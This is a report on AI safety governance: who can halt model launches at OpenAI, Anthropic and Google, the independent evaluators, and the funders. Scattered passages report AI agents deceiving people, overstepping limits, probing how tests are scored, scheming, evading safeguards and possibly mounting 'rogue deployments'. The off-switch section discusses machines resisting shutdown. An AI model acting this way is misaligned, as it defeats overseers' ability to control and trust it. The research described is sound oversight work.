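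The restriction probably cost Anthropic much revenue, but it also brought the company publicity and close ties to large customers, so it was easier to accept than a complete halt. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department overruled that decision, using export-control powers to order the company to suspend the model on national security grounds.

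### A short test of real authority

A reader can find out whether a safety team has real authority by asking who can refuse a launch and when that person last did. A good answer includes a name, a date and a model, and the refusal should have meant some loss for the company. It also helps to know who can dismiss that person, and whether a researcher can take a finding to the board if a manager disagrees with it.

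Who can stop a release also depends on what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under a rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, a flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a similar rule had applied in June, the staff who traced the suspicious activity would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's rules for launches are weaker. In November, OpenAI wrote that each new stage of a model's use requires a safety review, but said only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the result.

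OpenAI's board committee is fairly well placed to stop a release, because management cannot overrule it and it has formally asked for two delays. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a weaker position, since the chief executive can ignore its advice and replace its members. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a formal say in each decision, but there is no public example of the officer refusing a launch that the chief executive wanted.

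## Who controls the company above the safety team

Directors can replace a chief executive, close a safety team or rewrite the policy that lets the team delay a launch. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, so shareholders who want faster growth can vote in directors who will pursue it, and the safety team cannot stop them. How long the team keeps its authority depends on who chooses the directors and what the law allows them to consider.

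### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance profit, public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

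A company's legal form matters most when someone tries to buy it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public's interest.

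The legal form makes less difference to everyday decisions. Directors of an ordinary company can already delay a product if they think the delay is good for the business in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The duty to balance is also hard to enforce. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it, so members of the public who fear a dangerous model cannot. The shareholders must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

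The larger weakness is that shareholders normally still elect the board, and they can choose directors who don't want to put safety first even if the law allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by letting someone other than ordinary investors pick directors.

### OpenAI under its foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, and the non-profit that had governed it became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

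OpenAI's foundation controls the company through separate voting rights. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them. Its 26 percent stake would not normally be enough for control, and that stake shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares.

Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to object in return for several promises, including that the safety committee could halt a release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

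Almost the same people sit on both boards, which weakens these otherwise strong terms. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the company, including Sam Altman, was also a director of the foundation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a dangerous launch, the foundation could remove them only if most of them voted to remove themselves. The attorneys general required a second such foundation director within a year, but that would still be only two of the eight. The foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI stock, so a long launch delay could reduce the amount it can give away.

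### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. No trust or foundation picks Alphabet's directors, and its charter gives them no public purpose to weigh against shareholders' interests. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, which have given them a little over half of all votes. They are therefore the only shareholders who could force Alphabet to move faster.

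DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, including the kind of legal structure non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that year.

Alphabet can still support its safety researchers, and its advertising profits let it afford to delay a model more easily than a company that relies on investors' money could. But the researchers depend on the goodwill of Alphabet's managers and directors. If they lost that goodwill, nobody outside the company would have the right to intervene.

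### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but most of the control comes from two special shares that pay their holders nothing.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees who own no Anthropic stock, holds the single Class T share and uses it to elect most of the board. The seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells.

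Anthropic wrote in the filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", and that the trust's share carries no other vote on general shareholder matters. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, a broader power than the filing describes.

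The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. They get advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the charter as it stood before the listing. Trustees who objected to such a plan would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them.

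The founders' share was a late addition to Anthropic's prospectus. The first confidential draft had no such share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared seven drafts. The share was in the version Anthropic published on 26 October and remained after the amendment of 10 November.

### Counting the votes on a delayed model

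If Dario Amodei wanted to release a new Claude model despite tests suggesting that it hides its aims, and the dispute reached the board, the seven directors would decide. Shareholders don't vote on launches, so the founders' 50.1 percent gives them no direct say.

The trust elects four of the company's seven directors. In early October 2026 its choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by holders of common stock, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with preferred stock. Now that the company is listed, a general shareholder vote fills the seats the trust doesn't control, and the founders can decide that vote with their 50.1 percent.

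| How the directors divide | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust-elected directors want a delay, the other three don't | 4 | 3 | The board delays the model |
| One trust-elected director sides with management | 3 | 4 | The launch goes ahead |
| The fourth trust seat is empty, and the other directors split evenly | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |

The tie-break was in the charter in force in early October and applied only if the chief executive was a director with no conflict of interest in the vote. A tie was a real possibility. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that directors chosen by the trust first became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, so its choices had been a majority of the sitting directors for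 only a few weeks. In its filing, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, but this may not give it a majority of the sitting directors if it leaves a seat empty.

Directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan owe their duties to the company and its purposes, and any of them might decide that Amodei was right. The trust could then remove that director and elect another. The founders' share carries no vote on those seats. But the trustees would need to learn about the dispute in time and agree on what to do. Only four of the five trustee seats were occupied in October, so the trustees could also split evenly.

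### How the founders' vote ends and the trust can change

Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the original seven can direct it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. If one founder left and the other six divided evenly, public investors would in effect decide.

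The founders' vote has no expiry date. Lichtenberg reports that it ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, it ends about three years after fewer than three remain with the company. On either account, five of the seven have to leave first, which could take decades.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's share has no expiry date, but Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 description of the design, included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could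 not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

The charter that loops examined in October had no clause for overriding the trust. It let Anthropic convert the trust's share into common stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. loops concluded that any override was probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by then.

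Through the listing, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on a few specified matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders already hold a majority of the general vote, so on this reading the trust's main protection against them is the employees' willingness to refuse.

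Anthropic's employees could be good guardians of the trust, since many joined because they worry about AI. But they also work for the founders, and many own stock that could lose value in a long delay.

### Protection from shareholders, and from whom else?

Supporters of the trust point to a gap in the public benefit form, which frees directors to consider humanity's interests but leaves them with reason to please whoever elects them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as a refinement of the basic form. This refinement is sensible because most directors are now chosen by people who gain nothing when the share price rises.

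Investors will have good reason to press for revenue. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Public shareholders who want a model released to help pay for this can complain or sell, but they cannot vote out the board. The founders' share also spreads power among seven people, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, which Musk dominates alone.

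On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The voting structure should make that promise easier to keep, but it offers much less protection if Amodei and the other founders change their minds.

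The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth about $141 billion, or roughly $20 billion per founder. The founders have pledged to give most of it away, which weakens their financial motive to protect the share price, but a fall would still affect the company's staff, partners and ability to buy chips. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is "murky" what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders and used their board majority to correct the company's course.

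Critics also doubt that the trustees are the right people to make that judgement. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist who advises the government on security. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic's filing lists that field first among the kinds of expertise it wants from trustees. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers.

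The criticism is fair, though the trustees' backgrounds have some relevance to their main job, which is choosing directors. Bernanke, for example, has run a powerful institution through a crisis. But in a dispute over a delay, the trustees would have to judge whether the safety researchers or the chief executive had read the evidence correctly. They could do that much better with their own technical advisers and a way to hear from researchers without going through management.

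### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI has the only such structure in which the board and the chief executive have had a full confrontation. On 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Greg Brockman lost the chair and resigned from the company the same day.

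OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Investors had not elected them and could not remove them, and their duty was to the charity's mission. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did.

OpenAI reversed the board's decision within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go, including Sutskever, who now regretted the decision. Many employees had also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the deal in doubt. On 21 November the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors,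 Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The episode is strong evidence that the right to dismiss a chief executive is not enough to control a company when a rival can hire its staff and supply them with chips. On the fifth day the directors still had legal authority over the company, but by then they risked losing nearly all of its staff.

The directors also weakened their own position by giving staff no specific example of what Altman had done, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. Former directors testified about being misled by Altman, but that was in Musk's lawsuit, more than two years later (Fortune, 2026).

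The episode is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute over safety, because WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the events, found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that could point to a documented fault in a model might keep the support of many more employees. It might also ask for something less drastic than a dismissal, such as a delay. The two delays that Kolter's committee requested are not known to have set off a staff revolt.

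The outcome left Altman with fewer critics on the board. Fried, who co-wrote a paper described in Fortune, warns that guardians of a company's mission can bring about the opposite of what they intend. The paper calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling in the territory.

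Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before the crisis and designed their trust to be less disruptive. The trustees can change the board gradually but cannot dismiss anyone in management. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic during the design, still told TheWrap that a similar crisis could happen there. If the trustees replaced directors to force a delay, they would face employees who held valuable shares and had worked with the founders for years. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, those employees could join the founders in voting to overrule the trust, without needing to threaten to resign.

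## Setting up a research organisation outside the companies

A researcher who doesn't want to depend on a developer's founders and directors can start a separate organisation. Nobody at a developer can then close the group or move half its staff onto a product launch. The researcher gives up a good deal in return, and who else can interfere depends on the organisation's legal form.

### What founders gain and lose

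Freedom to publish is a common reason for leaving a company, and one that Miles Brundage gave when he left OpenAI. Outsiders can also compare companies, which a developer's own staff could hardly do credibly, and criticise all of them. They can study questions that no company has a commercial reason to pay for, such as how governments could check that nobody was secretly training a banned model.

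The biggest loss in working outside the companies is access to models and their training data, which Anthropic's researchers needed to trace the blackmail problem. Compute is also scarce. METR, the charity that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens".

Independent organisations also pay less. METR's best-paid employee in 2024 earned about $268,000 from the charity and a related organisation, according to the tax return reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a small non-profit. Developers now usually offer shares as well, which a charity cannot match.

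The table compares five organisations, each with a different legal form.

| Organisation | Legal form | Founded | Staff | Money | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US charity | 2023, out of another charity | 32 technical and operations staff in November 2026, plus leaders and policy staff | Spent $8.2 million in 2024 | Its own board |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | 2023 | About 37 in July 2026 | Seed investment, amount not announced | Three directors, one with a special duty to the mission |
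| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Part of the University of California, Berkeley | 2016 | Professors, doctoral students and a small permanent staff | No separate tax return | The university |
| AI Security Institute | Part of a UK government department | 2023 | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Ministers |
| LawZero | Canadian non-profit | 2025 | About 15 at its launch | About $30 million raised by its launch | Its own board |

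### A charity that assesses the developers

METR began as a project at another charity, the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to work on the theory of alignment. Christiano had previously led alignment work at OpenAI. In 2022 the centre hired Beth Barnes and started a project on how outsiders could evaluate the most advanced models, while Christiano continued to work on theory, according to METR's account, quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. The project, called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, the separation from the centre was announced on 19 September that year, and the new name dates from 4 December.

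Starting inside an existing organisation is sensible. Barnes could hire people and test models before the group needed its own board, accounts or tax status, and the group had a record to show donors by the time it separated. Founders who begin alone may wait a long time for the paperwork. Luthien, a smaller AI safety non-profit, was still waiting for the US tax authority to rule on whether donations to it were tax-deductible when it decided to become a company instead.

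In 2024 METR had revenue of $13.6 million, 99.7 percent of it from donations. It ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. Its tax return lists one person solely as a director, Adam Gleave, who was unpaid and runs FAR.AI, another AI safety charity. Some of METR's paid officers may also have sat on the board, but one outsider from the same field provides little oversight of a charity whose judgements matter to several of the world's most valuable companies.

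METR's most important result so far is its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

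METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The break-in at Hugging Face two months later fits this pattern fairly well, since the agents there were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored. No single developer could have produced the report, because none would have shown its best unreleased model to three rivals.

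### A company with investors

Apollo Research, which studies scheming, started in London in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a new project's money and handles its administration. Eighteen months later it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but lacked dependable funding. It was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

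In January 2026 Apollo Research left its sponsor and became a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its evaluations was growing faster than a non-profit could easily meet, and that it expected AI safety to become a large market (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors led by the venture firm 50Y paid for a separate product team, which is building tools to monitor AI coding agents. Donors still fund part of its research and policy work. Luthien gave similar reasons for converting, saying that grant cycles move more slowly than the market it wants to influence. It had also joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies.

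A conversion like this could give investors something that donors paid for. To address this, Apollo had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted to take along, then bought it from the non-profit at that price. At that point it had not yet decided the non-profit's future, but it planned to spend the remaining funds on the original mission.

Apollo also reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and would probably speak up if Apollo strayed from its mission. But the other directors can outvote the mission directors, who have one vote of three now and would have two of six on a six-member board. Apollo needs further safeguards and has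 said it is working on them.

Apollo's best-known result came while it was still a non-profit. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported that tests developed with Apollo had found behaviour consistent with scheming in leading models. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to AINews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, and a new training method cut covert actions by a factor of up to 30. Part of the improvement may have come from models noticing they were being tested. Researchers have no good way to rule that out, and the problem will get worse as models improve.

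### A university centre

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. University researchers have job security, a supply of doctoral students and no product to sell. The centre's best-known result, the "off-switch game", is the kind of work universities do well, because it needed mathematics and almost no compute.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell asked when a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. If the robot acts, the average result is +1. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −8, so the average is +5. A robot that is unsure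 what its owner wants therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off. The argument weakens if the owner often judges badly. It fails in the case people worry about most, where the robot becomes certain that it knows better than the owner.

Universities hire slowly, can't match a developer's compute, and keep control of the research centres they host. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was one of the field's founding bodies. The faculty it belonged to froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and it closed in April 2024. Donors were willing to support the institute, but it had no legal existence apart from the university, so it could not use their money to continue independently.

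### A government institute

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and does not need to raise donations. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, which makes it much larger than METR or Apollo Research. METR lists the institute among its funders, and the institute hired Apollo to develop tests for deception.

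The institute tests models for dangerous abilities and studies how well their safeguards hold. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that protections against biological misuse had improved between two models released six months apart, with the time experts needed to get past them rising from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Apollo Research adopted it in November 2024, according to the company's *Our blog* page.

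A government body can see classified information about weapons and brief ministers directly. But Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, notes that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test models only if developers agree. Ministers can also change the institute's purpose without asking its researchers. When they renamed it, they told it to concentrate on security threats and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. That did little harm to research on extreme risks, but a later government could use the same power to end that research.

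### A non-profit that builds its own AI

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an alternative to the AI agents most developers want, which pursue goals in the world. Bengio thinks a very capable agent is almost inherently dangerous. He proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which would form theories about the world and estimate the probability that a statement is true.

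One use of the Scientist AI could be as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), which is more a research plan than a result. The hardest question is whether a system without goals can understand the world as well as an agent that learns by trying things. LawZero would also have to persuade developers to adopt the guardrail, since it can't force them to.

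In January 2026 LawZero announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, whose other members include Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Because LawZero builds its own models, it depends less on developers for access than METR does, but the cost is a problem. Bengio expected the first $30 million or so to pay for about 18 months of basic research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 500 times that sum. LawZero can probably test its idea on small models, but to test it on frontier models it will need support from a government, a very large donor or one of the developers.

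### From research to advocating a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is unusual in having concluded that its own kind of research would not succeed in time. For most of its history it worked on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should behave, hoping that a proper theory would show how to build a safe one. In late 2020 it told supporters that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed.

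In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought that AI was advancing much faster than alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, and that only an international agreement to stop frontier development could allow enough time. They had also noticed that politicians and the public were more willing to listen after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the theorists left that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty.

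MIRI deserves credit for admitting failure, which few research organisations do. But its failure is weaker evidence about alignment research in general than its leaders suppose, because MIRI had mostly avoided working on the kind of AI that developers went on to build. Other groups' methods may do better. Now that MIRI advocates a halt to AI development, people who disagree with a halt will also read its technical claims as advocacy.

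The institute's accounts help explain how it could take such an unpopular position. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows that donations reached $25.8 million in 2021 and fell to about $600,000 in 2024, when the institute spent $6.5 million. It was drawing on savings and still had $15.2 million at the end of 2024, enough for more than two years of spending, so no donor could have stopped the change of direction by refusing the next grant.

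### Bodies that the developers created

Developers have also set up their own organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Member companies fund the non-profit, and their representatives make up its board. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and it helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous abilities in their models.

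That agreement is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the forum has little reason to publish a finding that embarrasses a member, and it cannot make members do anything. It is closer to a trade association with technical staff than to an independent research organisation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a body that they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that the companies' joint safety work had been going on for several weeks. Neither report describes a standards body that is already operating.

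Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. No launch had become public by early December. The body is separate from the White House Accord, which has six signatories.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives the fullest account of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety organisation. The organisation would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the organisation should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many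 developers of open models.

Auditor certification may come too late to be useful at first. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The three companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before there is anyone to certify them.

According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies modelled their planned body on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The plan lacks FINRA's legal backing. US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration. The companies have not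 said what the new body could do to a company that ignored it.

Smaller developers worry instead about a cartel, a charge raised by the Canadian AI company Cohere. Standards written by three market leaders could well include requirements that only market leaders can afford. A common standard for reporting incidents would still be better than letting each company choose what to disclose. The body would be easier to trust if people from outside the three companies held most of the votes on its standards.

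### How independence is lost

An outside organisation that gets most of its money from one funder can lose its independence without being given any orders, because its staff will tend to avoid projects that the funder dislikes. American charities have to publish their tax returns, which show how much came from donations, but the public version usually leaves out the donors' names. METR names many of its supporters on its website but doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether one gives far more than the rest. The size of an organisation's reserve is a useful second check, and by that measure MIRI was much safer than METR at the end of 2024.

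A single large customer has a similar effect. Charities report income from customers under "program services" in their tax returns, and METR reported none for 2024. It has since taken a small contract with the European AI Office. Free use of a company's models may not appear as income at all. Apollo's conversion makes its customer income harder to check, because a private American company does not have to publish a comparable return. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring tools while Apollo was evaluating its models, outsiders would have to rely on Apollo to tell them. Investors can create the same conflict. Anthropic bought a small stake in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire's researchers study models of the kind Anthropic sells.

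Independent organisations also lose staff to the companies. MIRI's tax returns list Evan Hubinger among its best-paid employees from 2020 to 2022, on about $150,000 a year, and Hubinger now works on alignment at Anthropic. Rohin Shah, who took a doctorate at Russell's centre, and Anca Dragan, who taught there, went to Google DeepMind. People who make these moves bring good ideas to the companies. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to write a lenient report, and an organisation that loses its senior people every two years has to keep rebuilding its expertise. People also move from the companies to independent organisations, as Kokotajlo did, and bring knowledge of how a developer works.

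Board lists can also show that a board lacks independence from the founder. In 2024 Yudkowsky chaired MIRI's board and was its best-paid employee, at about $600,000. That isn't improper if the other directors set his pay, but a board led by an employee is badly placed to tell that employee that a strategy has failed.

The same few people also hold, or are considered for, many of the roles in this field. 李 reports that the companies' working group has considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers to the planned standards authority, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano already sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people understand the subject well enough for these jobs. But METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. If Barnes took the post,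 every METR assessment of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would need such a disclosure.

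## Paying for independent safety research

Independent organisations depend on a few funders, whose announced sums are hard to compare. A funder may set a target, approve a grant a year later and pay it in instalments over three more years. Press reports tend to describe each of these steps as giving the money, although only the instalments fund salaries.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field). The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin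 Moskovitz.

These figures are commitments. A three-year grant can count in full in the year it is approved, so recipients will probably receive a good part of the 2026 total in 2027 or later. A few very large grants make up much of that total. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in the whole year. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

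Coefficient Giving is spending so much so soon for two reasons. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors to enter the field, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well, so a grant now helps them more than the same grant in two years. Both reasons are sensible, though the second depends on donors who have not yet given anything.

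### The smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI (JuanGarcia, 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). For its 2026 rounds, the fund estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million, with recommendations due through the autumn. The higher figure is about 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

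The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, supports individuals and new projects. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its grants at $5,000 to $200,000 and warns of possible delays during the fund's transition. Delays matter because someone who wants six months' pay to test an idea has few other places to apply. An officer at a large foundation who must give out tens of millions of dollars a year can't spend long on a request for $20,000.

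Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million in 2021, which meant it could give far more than it had in 2015. In 2021 the institute announced a $25 million grants programme. It also spends money on campaigning and on rating AI companies, so its wealth is a poor guide to how much research it funds. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in February 2025.

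Some funds pool money from companies and foundations. The AI Safety Fund has over $10 million, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn among the donors. Adding up all the funders' totals will therefore count some of this money twice.

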